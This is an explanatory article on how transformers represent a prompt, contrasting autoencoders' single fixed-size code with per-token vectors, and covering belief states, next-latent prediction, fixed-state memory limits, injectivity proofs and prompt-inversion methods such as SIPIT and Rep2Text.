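# How transformers represent a prompt: one vector per token versus a single latent code

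## What an autoencoder keeps of an input and what a transformer keeps

A neural network represents an input, such as an image or a sentence, as one or more vectors, which are lists of numbers. An autoencoder with a bottleneck turns each input into a single vector of fixed size, called the code, and all later computation starts from that code. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a vector for each token (a small piece of text) at every layer. In a model with 32 layers, a prompt (the text a user gives the model) of 500 tokens therefore has 16,000 vectors, and no single one of them is the vector for the whole prompt. The difference matters to anyone who wants to compare two texts by comparing two vectors, or to say where in a model a concept is represented.

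### The autoencoder and its single code

Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020), in *Autoencoders*, define an autoencoder by two functions. An encoder *A* maps an input *x* of *n* numbers to a code of *p* numbers, and a decoder *B* maps the code back to *n* numbers. Training adjusts both functions to minimize the average reconstruction loss Δ(*x*, *B*(*A*(*x*))), which measures how far the output is from the input, usually as a squared difference. The data need no labels because each input is its own target.

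Nothing so far stops the network from simply copying *x*. The most common remedy is to make *p* smaller than *n*. The code is then a bottleneck, a narrow point through which all information about the input must pass to reach the decoder. When both functions are linear, the result matches principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for summarizing many measurements in a few. Training a network to reproduce its input dates from 1986. *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks* (2006) showed that deep autoencoders with a small central layer could produce much better codes than the linear method if training began from good initial weights.

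If an autoencoder's code is too small, the rebuilt image can show a different digit as well as lose sharpness. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, used 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 gray values. With a code of 16 numbers, the rebuilt digits were imperfect, but a reader could nearly always recognize them. With 64 numbers they were much better. With 8, a 4 came back as a 9, and a 2 came back as something close to a 3. The power of the encoder and decoder also matters. Bank and colleagues point out that even a code of one number could be enough if the encoder and decoder were powerful enough to give every training example its own index.

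Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The decoder rebuilds the input from a code drawn at random from that distribution. Training adds a penalty to the reconstruction loss, and the penalty grows as the distribution departs from a standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution. This packs the distributions for all inputs into one region with few gaps, so that a random point in the region decodes to something plausible. A basic variational autoencoder still passes one fixed-size code per input to the decoder.

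### A prompt inside a transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which use a single stack of layers to predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the whole computation in pseudocode, and the prompt "The river burst its bank" is long enough to illustrate it.

The first step splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed list. For simplicity, this example treats each of the five words as one token. The model looks up each token's vector in a table learned in training. At this stage, "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about money or water. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, compares this starting vector to a dictionary entry that lists every sense of the word.

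The five vectors then go through the layers in parallel. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. The layer adds each result to the vector already at that position, so the vector is a running sum. Researchers call this sum the residual stream and usually cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for the term. A token vector is the value of this sum at one token and one layer.

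Attention is a weighted average. The layer multiplies each token vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it multiplies the query at "bank" with the key at each position, number by number, and sums the products to get one score per position. It scales and exponentiates the scores, then divides each by their total to get positive weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using these weights. If the weight on "river" is large, the value from "river" contributes more to the average and moves the vector at "bank" toward the riverbank sense. Each layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel with different matrices.

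A decoder-only model adds a causal mask, which lets each token use information from itself and earlier tokens but not from later ones. The layer applies the mask by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Word order therefore determines where the model can combine two pieces of information. In "The river burst its bank", the vector at "bank" can include information from "river". In "The bank of the river", it cannot do so at any layer because "river" comes later, so the model can first combine the two words at "river".

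After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix and turns the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This step uses only one vector, but the model could draw on all the earlier positions through attention in each layer while computing that vector.

The mask also saves computation. Because a later token can't change the vectors of an earlier one, the model can compute each token's keys and values once and store them in the key-value cache. As the model writes its answer, it computes new vectors only for the newest token and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache.

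### The count for a 500-token prompt

Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each head is therefore 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers wide. Each group of four heads shares one set of keys and values, so each layer has only 8 sets. A token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, so a 500-token prompt is about 2,000 characters long.

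| What one keeps of the prompt | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One vector of the model's width | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| The token vectors after the last layer | 500 × 4,096 | 2,048,000 |
| The key-value cache | 500 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 × 2 (key and value) | 32,768,000 |
| The token vectors after every layer | 500 × 32 × 4,096 | 65,536,000 |

The last layer's output alone holds 500 times as many numbers as one vector, and the cache holds 8,000 times as many. The cache does not include the last layer's output, because each layer computes its keys and values from the vectors that enter it. Later tokens therefore never read the last layer's output for earlier tokens, so the cache is the figure to use for how much the model has available while it continues a text.

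The ratio also depends on length. A single code is the same size for a greeting as for a novel, while the cache grows by 65,536 numbers with every token. At 128,000 tokens, a length Meta used to train Llama 3, the cache would hold about 8.4 billion numbers.

Meta shared keys and values among heads to speed up the model and shrink this cache, which would otherwise be four times as large. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, goes further. According to *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, it compresses each token's keys and values, for all heads together, into 512 numbers, plus 64 for position, at each of its 61 layers. By that count, a 500-token prompt takes about 17.6 million numbers. The model compresses each token separately, so the number of vectors still grows with the prompt, though the compression could fairly be called a bottleneck.

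These figures all measure capacity. The model computes the whole cache from 500 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 128,000, so the 33 million numbers in the cache must be highly redundant. The count therefore does not show that 4,096 numbers would be too few to hold the prompt.

### The translation systems that had a bottleneck

Some earlier language models kept a single fixed-size state instead of a vector for every token. Around 2014, several groups built translation systems from recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update their state after each word. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used one such network to read an English sentence and a second to produce the French translation from the first network's final state, which had 8,000 numbers. The second network received no other information about the English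 sentence, so the state worked like an autoencoder's code, except that the target was a translation instead of a copy.

Others soon reported that such systems had trouble with long sentences. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) tested one with 1,000 hidden units. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, it reached 20.99 for sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.92 for sentences of all lengths. A conventional system built on phrase tables showed no such drop (32.00 and 33.30). They wrote that the most obvious explanation was that a fixed-length vector has too little capacity for a long and complicated sentence. However, their training data contained no sentence longer than 30 words, so some of the drop may have come from the lack of long examples. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine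 Translation* (2014) reported that the trouble began at about 20 words and proposed a workaround of cutting long sentences into clauses and translating them one by one.

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) replaced the single vector with a vector of 2,000 numbers for each source word. The encoder produced these vectors by running over the sentence in both directions. Before each output word, a small network scored every source vector against the current state of the decoder, turned the scores into weights and passed the weighted sum to the decoder. This is attention, in nearly the form that transformers use. With the same data and training procedure, and training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75. With attention, the score did not decline on sentences of 50 words or more. Even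 when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the system with attention scored higher than the single-vector system trained on sentences of up to 50.

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" gives an example of the kind of error a single-vector system can make. The source sentence defines an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital, "based on his status as a health care worker". The single-vector system translated the first part correctly but ended with a phrase that means "based on his state of health". The system with attention translated the ending correctly.

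The 2014 translation results are strong evidence that a fixed vector was a poor arrangement for learning to translate, but weaker evidence about how much such a vector can contain. Sutskever and colleagues found that their system had no difficulty with long sentences once they fed it the English words in reverse order. That change alone raised the score from 25.9 to 30.6, with the vector no larger than before. Their explanation, which they called incomplete, was that reversal puts the first English words next to the first French ones and so makes the connection easier to learn. A single reversed network also scored higher than the best attention system of Bahdanau and colleagues on the full test set, 30.59 against 28.45, though it had a much larger vocabulary, which helps on that test. The attention system improved on its single-vector rival at every sentence length, which a shortage of space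 in long sentences would not by itself explain. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, says that a large enough single-vector system could translate perfectly in theory, but that it is worrying to give a sentence of one word and a sentence of a hundred the same space.

The first transformer, published in 2017, was also a translation system. It dropped the recurrent networks and kept attention, both within each sentence and from the translation to the source. Later decoder-only models run the prompt and the answer through a single stack of layers.

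### A sentence autoencoder

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built a variational autoencoder that uses one recurrent network to encode a sentence into a single code and another to decode it. They hoped the code would capture properties of the whole sentence, such as topic and style, which a model that predicts one word at a time doesn't have to represent in one place.

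An autoencoder can decode points on the straight line between the codes of two sentences. An ordinary autoencoder produced nonsense between a sentence about groceries and one about horses ("horses are to buy any groceries"). A variational autoencoder produced grammatical sentences throughout, with topic and structure changing in small steps. But its reconstructions were loose. It returned "I went to the kitchen" unchanged, but turned "we looked out at the setting sun" into "they were laughing at the same time". Its codes seemed to record the number of words, their parts of speech and something of the topic, and its reconstructions became less accurate as sentences grew longer.

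Getting anything into the code at all was harder. In nearly all straightforward training runs, the encoder ended up producing the same cloud for every sentence, and the decoder worked as a plain language model, predicting each word from the words before it. Bowman and colleagues countered this by gradually increasing the penalty and hiding some of the preceding words from the decoder. Even then, on a standard collection of newspaper text, the code accounted for only 2 units of a total loss of 101 per sentence, and a language model without a code did slightly better, at 100. When the decoder could see no preceding words, the code's share rose to 15 units, and the model's loss was 125, compared with 135 for its counterpart without a code. Bowman and colleagues interpreted this to mean that the encoder stores in the code only what local word statistics cannot supply.

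### Exceptions, and how to get one vector from many

The distinction between one code and many vectors does not exactly match the distinction between autoencoders and transformers, because some autoencoders also keep many vectors. Michelucci describes the code as a tensor, an array that can have any shape, and many image autoencoders keep a grid of codes, one for each region of the picture. Bowman and colleagues mention models of speech, handwriting and music that have a separate code for each time step, but rejected that approach because they wanted a summary of the whole input. An autoencoder's hidden layer can also be wider than the input, instead of forming a bottleneck, if training keeps most of that layer's values near zero.

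A transformer can also have a place for a summary. BERT, a Google model from 2018, has no causal mask, so each token's vector can draw on the whole text. Every input begins with a special token, whose final vector is used for judgments about the text as a whole, such as whether a review is favorable. BERT still keeps a vector for every other token, so the information in the text doesn't have to pass through the summary token alone.

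Decoder-only models usually have no such token, so anyone who wants one vector for a prompt must choose a readout, a rule that turns many token vectors into one. Mean pooling averages the token vectors. Last-token readout keeps only the final token's vector, which is the only one that can draw on the entire prompt under a causal mask. This choice is older than transformers. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote the step from many states to one vector as a function *q*, which returned the last state in the system of Sutskever and colleagues. For the 500-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, either readout reduces the last layer's 2,048,000 numbers to 4,096, but the two lose different information.

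## Why next-token training does not force a summary into one vector

Last-token readout keeps the only vector that can draw on the whole prompt, but that vector does not have to summarize the prompt. Ordinary training scores the final layer's vector only on how well it predicts the next token. The model predicts subsequent tokens from the vectors at later positions, which can draw on earlier positions through attention.

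### What training requires of the last vector

At each position, training compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives these probabilities as softmax(*W* · LN(*h*)), where *h* is the final-layer vector at that position, LN rescales it, *W* is the output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Two vectors that produce the same probabilities have the same training error at that position, whatever else they contain.

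Errors at later positions can't change this, because no later position uses *h*. Later positions do use the keys and values from this position's earlier layers, and training adjusts those layers to make them useful. Suppose a medical report gives a patient's name in the first line and repeats it 400 tokens later. When the model has to write the name again, attention can retrieve it from the first line. Each final-layer vector in between is only used to predict the next word at its own position, and that word may have nothing to do with the name.

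### Two histories with the same next token

Researchers call a complete summary of the past a belief state. A vector *b*, computed from the tokens so far, is a belief state if

P(future | *b*) = P(future | past)

for every possible future, where the future is the entire rest of the sequence. Someone who had only *b* could then write continuations with the same probabilities as someone who had read the whole text. A belief state need not be short, since a full copy of the text also meets the definition. For last-token readout, what matters is whether the single vector at the last position is one.

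Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, give a counterexample in a language with only two sentences, ACA and BCB, which are equally likely. Their predictor has a final vector of two numbers:

| Tokens so far | Final vector | Next token | Whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 1) | C | CA |
| B | (−1, 1) | C | CB |
| AC | (1, −1) | A | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B | B |

No predictor can do better, because the only loss is one bit on the first letter, which is a coin flip. Yet the vector after A is the same as the vector after B, so it contains no information about how the sentence will end. A transformer can easily do this, because attention at C can retrieve the first letter and add it to the vector there.

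Training a model to predict several tokens at once does not force it to put a summary into one vector either. Hu and colleagues use the sentences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, in which D means that the next two letters are the same and S means that they differ. After either D or S, the second letter is equally likely to be A or B, and so is the third. A model that predicts these two letters separately can therefore use the same vector for D and S and still have the lowest possible loss, even though D and S are never followed by the same pair of letters.

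These existence proofs show that a perfect next-token predictor can lack a belief state in its final vector, not that every trained transformer does. A real model may well give A and B slightly different vectors (a model that does this for every pair of different prompts is injective), but next-token training doesn't reward making the difference large or easy to use.

Hu and colleagues also found the problem in trained models. In their star-graph task, several paths lead out from a start node, and the model must write the path to a goal node. After the first step, each node has only one onward edge, so a next-token model soon learns to follow edges and picks the first step at random. With five paths, it succeeds at most a fifth of the time. Hu and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the later nodes of the path from a model's internal vectors. The next-token model's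 vectors contained only part of this information.

To force a summary into one vector, the Belief State Transformer adds a second transformer that reads the end of the text backward. The output network receives one forward vector for the beginning and one backward vector for the ending, and must predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. If it does this perfectly, the forward vector is a belief state, meaning that it contains everything about the beginning that matters for the future. This follows because the network can generate the rest of the text backward. It starts with an empty ending, predicts the final token, adds it to the ending, predicts the token before that, and so on until the text is complete. Its only information about the beginning comes from the forward vector, so that vector must contain everything the procedure needs.

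This model solved all the star graphs in the test, and probes could decode every future node from its vectors. But on a collection of children's stories, the original version trained about 15 times more slowly than an ordinary transformer and had a higher next-token loss (1.013 against 0.929). A revised version, which uses 2 percent of the possible pairs of beginnings and endings, closed the gap in loss but still trained about four times more slowly.

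### Next-Latent Prediction

Another method, which takes less computation, is to train the transformer so that each final vector can be used to predict the next one. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a small extra network alongside the transformer. This network receives only the final vector *h*ₜ and the next token, with no access to earlier tokens, and is trained to predict the transformer's next final vector, *h*ₜ₊₁. After training, the transformer can run without the extra network.

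Their theorem has two conditions:

1. The output step gives the true next-token probabilities from *h*ₜ.
2. The small network gives the correct *h*ₜ₊₁ from *h*ₜ and the next token alone.

If both hold exactly, *h*ₜ is a belief state at every position. The proof works backward from the end of the sequence. At the last step only one token remains, so the first condition is enough. Now suppose *h*ₜ₊₁ is a belief state. We can use *h*ₜ to draw the next token with the right probability, and the small network then gives *h*ₜ₊₁. Since *h*ₜ₊₁ is enough to predict all the tokens after that, *h*ₜ is a belief state too. The same argument applies to each earlier position.

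In the language of ACA and BCB, the vectors after AC and BC must differ because different letters come next. If A and B shared a vector, the small network would receive the same input in both cases (that vector and the letter C) and could not produce two different outputs. Training therefore has to separate A from B one step before the difference affects the next token.

The training loss adds two terms to the usual next-token loss. One measures the distance between the predicted and actual vectors, and the other compares the token probabilities computed from them. Teoh and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens. One test used random routes through Manhattan. Another, Countdown, requires a model to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. The largest models had 1.3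 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of web text.

| Measurement | Next-token | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan: valid routes between new pairs of points | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Manhattan: valid routes despite forced detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Manhattan: effective number of dimensions in the final vectors | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Countdown: problems solved, looking 1 step further ahead | 33.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% |
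| Countdown: problems solved, looking 8 steps further ahead | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| 1.3-billion-parameter model: average benchmark accuracy | 58.82% | 58.69% | 59.21% |
| 1.3-billion-parameter model: perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 10.52 | 11.00 | 10.88 |

(The next-token model has no look-ahead setting, so its Countdown figure is the same in both rows.)

All the Manhattan models chose a legal next turn 100 percent of the time, so next-token accuracy alone could not reveal the differences in the table. The next-latent model also solved nearly all star graphs with two, five or seven paths, while the Belief State Transformer began to fail on the largest graphs. On children's stories, probes on the next-latent model's final vectors were the best at predicting tokens up to 20 positions ahead.

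The evidence for ordinary language is weaker. The gain in benchmark accuracy is small and uneven across tasks, and perplexity is slightly worse than with ordinary training. Multi-token prediction, which lacks the guarantee, did nearly as well on several of the synthetic measurements. Text generation gives better evidence that the vectors contain more information about later tokens. The small network can start from a final vector and draft several tokens for the full model to check. On Wikipedia text, the full model accepted an average of 4.59 drafted tokens at a time, although training extended only two steps ahead.

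Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, used the same objective in models trained on 10 million words. The objective mattered less than their change to the attention mechanism, but it improved results on five of seven fine-tuned language tasks and made the models better at accounting for human reading times.

### Why small transformers can contain belief states anyway

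In 2024, another group found belief states in transformers that had only ordinary next-token training. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated their training data with hidden Markov models. These are simple machines that move among a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer never sees the hidden state, but can keep a probability for each one. If *η* is the list of these probabilities and *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of chances of emitting token *x* and moving from one state to another, then the observer updates *η* on seeing *x* to

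*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / sum(*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾).

The list *η* fixes the probability of every possible continuation, so it is a belief state.

Their first machine, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each *η* is a point in a triangle. The points that an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of the transformer's final-layer vector to the triangle, and it reproduced the fractal, even on the 80 percent of inputs they hadn't used to fit it. When they shuffled the pairing of inputs and belief states, the fractal disappeared and all points landed at the center.

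A second machine repeatedly emits two random bits and then a bit that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next bit. For example, an observer who knows the position in the cycle gives the second bit even odds whether the first was 0 or 1, but needs the first bit to predict the third. Shai and colleagues could recover the full belief state only by joining the vectors of all layers at a position into one long vector, because no single layer, including the final one, contained it. Distances between the recovered belief states closely matched the true distances (*R*² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well (*R*² = 0.31).

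The two sets of results are compatible. The proof by Hu and colleagues concerns the vector that enters the output step, and in the second machine that vector lacked the full belief state. In Mess3, different beliefs generally give different next-token probabilities, so a good next-token predictor has to keep them distinct through the last layer. When two beliefs give the same next-token probabilities, the last layers can merge them, while earlier layers keep the difference available for later positions.

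Even the vectors of all layers at one position do not have to contain a belief state. In the sentences ACCCA and BCCCB, the model needs the first letter only at the third C, to predict the last letter. Attention can bring it there directly from the first position, so no layer at the first or second C has to carry it. Shai and colleagues present the idea that a belief state is spread across layers as a hypothesis that their results support, since the proof they rely on covers recurrent networks. Their machines also had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, they expect exact beliefs to need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could keep at best a compressed version. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that attention itself makes the updates differ from those of the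 ideal observer.

### Models with a memory of fixed size

A recurrent network has to summarize the past because later steps get information about earlier tokens only through its fixed-size state. If the state drops a detail that matters 400 tokens later, the network can't recover it. The best possible recurrent predictor must therefore keep a belief state, a summary of everything in the past that helps predict future tokens. State-space models such as Mamba have the same constraint.

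A fixed-size state limits how much text a model can copy exactly. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a counting argument. Suppose a model reads *L* random tokens from an alphabet of *D* and must then repeat them. There are *D*ᴸ possible strings. If the state can take only |*S*| different values, the model can produce at most |*S*| different outputs, so it can repeat at most a fraction |*S*|/*D*ᴸ of the strings correctly. To succeed on half of them, it needs about *L* log₂ *D* bits of state, which grows in proportion to the string's length.

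A transformer avoids the limit because its cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that finds where the last *n* tokens appeared earlier and outputs the token that came next. It can fail only if a run of *n* tokens occurs twice, and for random strings the probability of this is below *L*²/*D*ⁿ.

In experiments with models of about 160 million parameters trained to copy random letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. After both were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while a transformer with a suitable position encoding copied up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly. Among models already trained on ordinary text, a transformer with 410 million parameters was better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at finding a number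 in a phone book of 70 or more entries.

The advantage disappeared when the models received the search key before the text. Mamba could then ignore everything that did not match, and it handled longer texts perfectly. A fixed-size state works well when the input specifies in advance what the model will need.

The counting argument does not explain all these failures. Jelassi and colleagues note that 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and that their larger Mamba models had enough bits to hold passages they could not copy. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) separated the effects of capacity and training. In linear attention, each layer adds the product of every token's key and value to a single matrix instead of storing them separately. Models trained specifically for copying could recall about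 one random token for every 30 numbers in that matrix.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then tested how well language models copy passages of ordinary text, supplying the correct previous tokens at each step. On 4,096-token passages, one linear-attention model predicted about 50 percent of the tokens correctly, barely more than it did without seeing the passage. After training on copying, with no change in the size of its state, it reached 99.8 percent, so much of the practical gap came from training. But the model also became worse at general prediction, as its accuracy without the passage fell from 49.4 to 22.4 percent. On 16,384-token passages, copying accuracy fell to 62 percent, although further training on long passages raised it to 98 percent.

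Some recent models combine both kinds of memory. Qwen3.5, for example, has three layers with a fixed-size state for each layer with attention. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested such models by having them read a text, then keeping either the attention cache or the recurrent state and resetting the other. It concluded that the recurrent state does not work as a memory for looking up particular items. Recurrence is useful for tasks where each step changes a state and the order matters. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) reports that transformers of fixed depth are weak at these tasks. For example, the small network of Teoh and colleagues learned to combine permutations from sequences of 12 steps and was still more than 95 percent accurate at 36 steps, where the transformer it had trained with failed.

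### What a single code allows

An autoencoder's codes are all points in one space, so one can measure the distance between any two inputs, move along the line between them, draw a new point at random, and decode a point back into an input. Last-token readout also puts every prompt in one space, so it provides distances and intermediate points. It provides no decoder, because the model's output step turns the vector only into probabilities for the next token. It also provides no rule for choosing random points that correspond to real prompts. Distances may also be misleading, since two prompts with very different continuations can have nearby vectors if their next word is the same.

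Keeping all the token vectors also makes prompts harder to compare, interpolate and sample. A 5-token prompt and a 500-token prompt have different numbers of vectors, so subtracting one from the other has no meaning. Padding the shorter prompt with zeros would allow a position-by-position comparison, but an extra word at the start would shift everything after it and make two nearly identical prompts look far apart. A useful distance therefore needs a rule for matching vectors. Interpolation needs such a rule too, as well as a way to choose how many vectors the midpoint should have. Sampling a prompt would require drawing a length and then a set of vectors that fit together, since 500 vectors drawn independently would almost never correspond to a text.

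Text diffusion systems, which generate text by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, have to solve these problems in practice. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) starts from the token vectors of a pretrained encoder. It adds a second encoder, which reshapes them into a space that is easier to sample from, and decoders that convert the result back to text. With texts of up to 128 tokens, *Cosmos* (2025) reports steadily better generation as its latent space grows from 16 to 128 vectors. In *DiLaDiff* (2026), the decoder recovered more of the original tokens as the space grew, until it reached about half the uncompressed size, but a larger space did not always produce better text, because larger spaces can be harder to sample from.

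### A latent space for sets of vectors

Henderson and Fehr (2022), in *A Variational AutoEncoder for Transformers with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, built a latent space in which the number of vectors can vary. Their model has an encoder and a separate decoder, which receives information about the input only through the encoder's vectors. The decoder's attention can take a weighted average of any number of these vectors, and their order does not affect the result. Henderson and Fehr therefore treat the set as a probability distribution, with a weighted point at each vector. On this view, a query is a noisy observation of a vector drawn from the distribution, and attention returns the best estimate of that vector. They prove that the formula for this estimate is exactly the standard attention formula.

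A variational autoencoder also needs a distribution to draw its codes from. Here each code is itself a distribution, so Henderson and Fehr use a Dirichlet process, a standard way to assign probabilities to distributions with any number of components. For each token, the encoder outputs a mean, a spread and a weight. During training, the model draws a noisy vector and a weight for each token, and the decoder must rebuild the text from them. A penalty encourages noisier vectors and smaller weights. If a weight reaches zero, the decoder can no longer use that vector. The bottleneck thus limits how much information each vector holds and how many vectors remain, but a longer text can still keep more of them.

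To generate a text, the model samples a length from those in the training data, samples a set of vectors for that length, and decodes the set. In initial experiments on Wikipedia articles, it could reconstruct and generate sentences. *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) applied the same bottleneck to pretrained transformers. The models behaved as before when no noise was added, and some noise made them better at summarizing kinds of text they had not seen in training.

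## How much of a prompt one vector can hold

The difference between one vector and many would matter much less if a single token vector already contained the whole prompt. This is plausible given the number of bits involved. A token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits, so 500 tokens need at most about 8,500 bits. A token vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, nearly eight times as many. 500 tokens of ordinary text need far fewer than 8,500 bits, because a language model can often predict the next token from the previous ones.

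The bit count only shows that there is enough room. Whether a vector "contains" a prompt can mean three different things:

- **Identification:** no other prompt produces the same vector.
- **Decoding:** a practical procedure can turn the vector back into the text.
- **Use:** the model can work from the vector about as well as from the prompt itself, for example to answer questions about it.

A representation can have some of these properties without the others. A checksum identifies a file for practical purposes, but nobody can rebuild the file from it. Anyone can unpack a zip archive, but a plain-text search won't find the text inside until they do.

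### Different prompts almost surely give different vectors

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers have the identification property with probability one, so different prompts have different last-token vectors. The theorem assumes that the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, that training takes a finite number of gradient steps of size less than one, and that every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the usual components satisfy.

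For the proof, let *θ* be the list of all the model's weights and *r*(*s*; *θ*) the last-token vector for prompt *s*. For two different prompts *s* and *s*′, define

*h*(*θ*) = ‖*r*(*s*; *θ*) − *r*(*s*′; *θ*)‖².

The function *h* is zero exactly when the two vectors are equal. It is real-analytic because the components are, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. One choice of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts end differently, the weights can make the last vector depend only on the last token and its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can put nearly all its attention on the first difference. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the two vectors equal. There are finitely many prompts up to a given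 length, so the same is true for all pairs at once.

The probability that two vectors coincide stays at zero after any finite number of training steps, because each gradient step is a real-analytic map of the weights. Apart from exceptions with zero volume, such a step can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it to zero volume.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, other text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token vectors of all 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The smallest distances in four of the models were:

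| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

A second test added every token in the vocabulary to the end of each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors, then compared the results. For Gemma-3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. However, the prompts in each pair differ only in their final token, which affects the last vector most directly. Two long prompts that differ in one early word would be a harder test.

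The theorem also treats the numbers in a vector as exact. With 16-bit numbers, there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than possible vectors of width 4,096, so some prompts must share a vector. Nearly all possible prompts of that length are gibberish, so this isn't a practical problem, but it means the guarantee can't hold for every long prompt on a real computer.

A more important limit is that a model with random weights already has the identification property, so the property can't be evidence that training has put a summary of the prompt into the last vector. Strictly speaking, the property even makes the last vector a belief state, since a vector that identifies the prompt also determines the probability of every continuation. The two-letter example of Hu and colleagues is an exception only because its vectors are exactly equal. In their trained models, probes still found only part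 of the path that the model needed. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails, the information is not missing. This is true in a strict sense that makes no distinction between a large difference and one too small for any later computation to use.

### SIPIT reads the vectors at every position

Nikolaou and colleagues also present SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a model's internal vectors. It needs the vector at every position of one layer, not just the last position. Because of the causal mask, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token. SIPIT tries tokens there until the model produces the observed vector. It then keeps that token fixed and tries tokens at the second position, and so on to the end.

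Recovering a prompt of *T* tokens by checking them one at a time takes at most *T* × |*V*| attempts, where |*V*| is the vocabulary size. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 2.6 million attempts. Someone with only the last vector can't check the tokens one at a time, and would have to search blindly among 128,000²⁰ possible prompts, a number with more than 100 digits.

In practice, SIPIT needs far fewer attempts than the limit because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts in versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to 4 bits, trying less than 0.22 percent of the vocabulary on average.

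These results matter for privacy, since anyone who obtains a model's stored token vectors can recover the user's text. They are not evidence that one vector is enough to recover it. Nikolaou and colleagues state that recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the final-layer vectors at all positions.

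### Decoding the last token's vector

Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, tried to reconstruct a text from its last token's vector alone. They trained a small network, called an adapter, to turn this vector into several input vectors for a second language model, which then generates the reconstruction. The training data were 640,000 short Wikipedia passages, each paired with its last-token vector.

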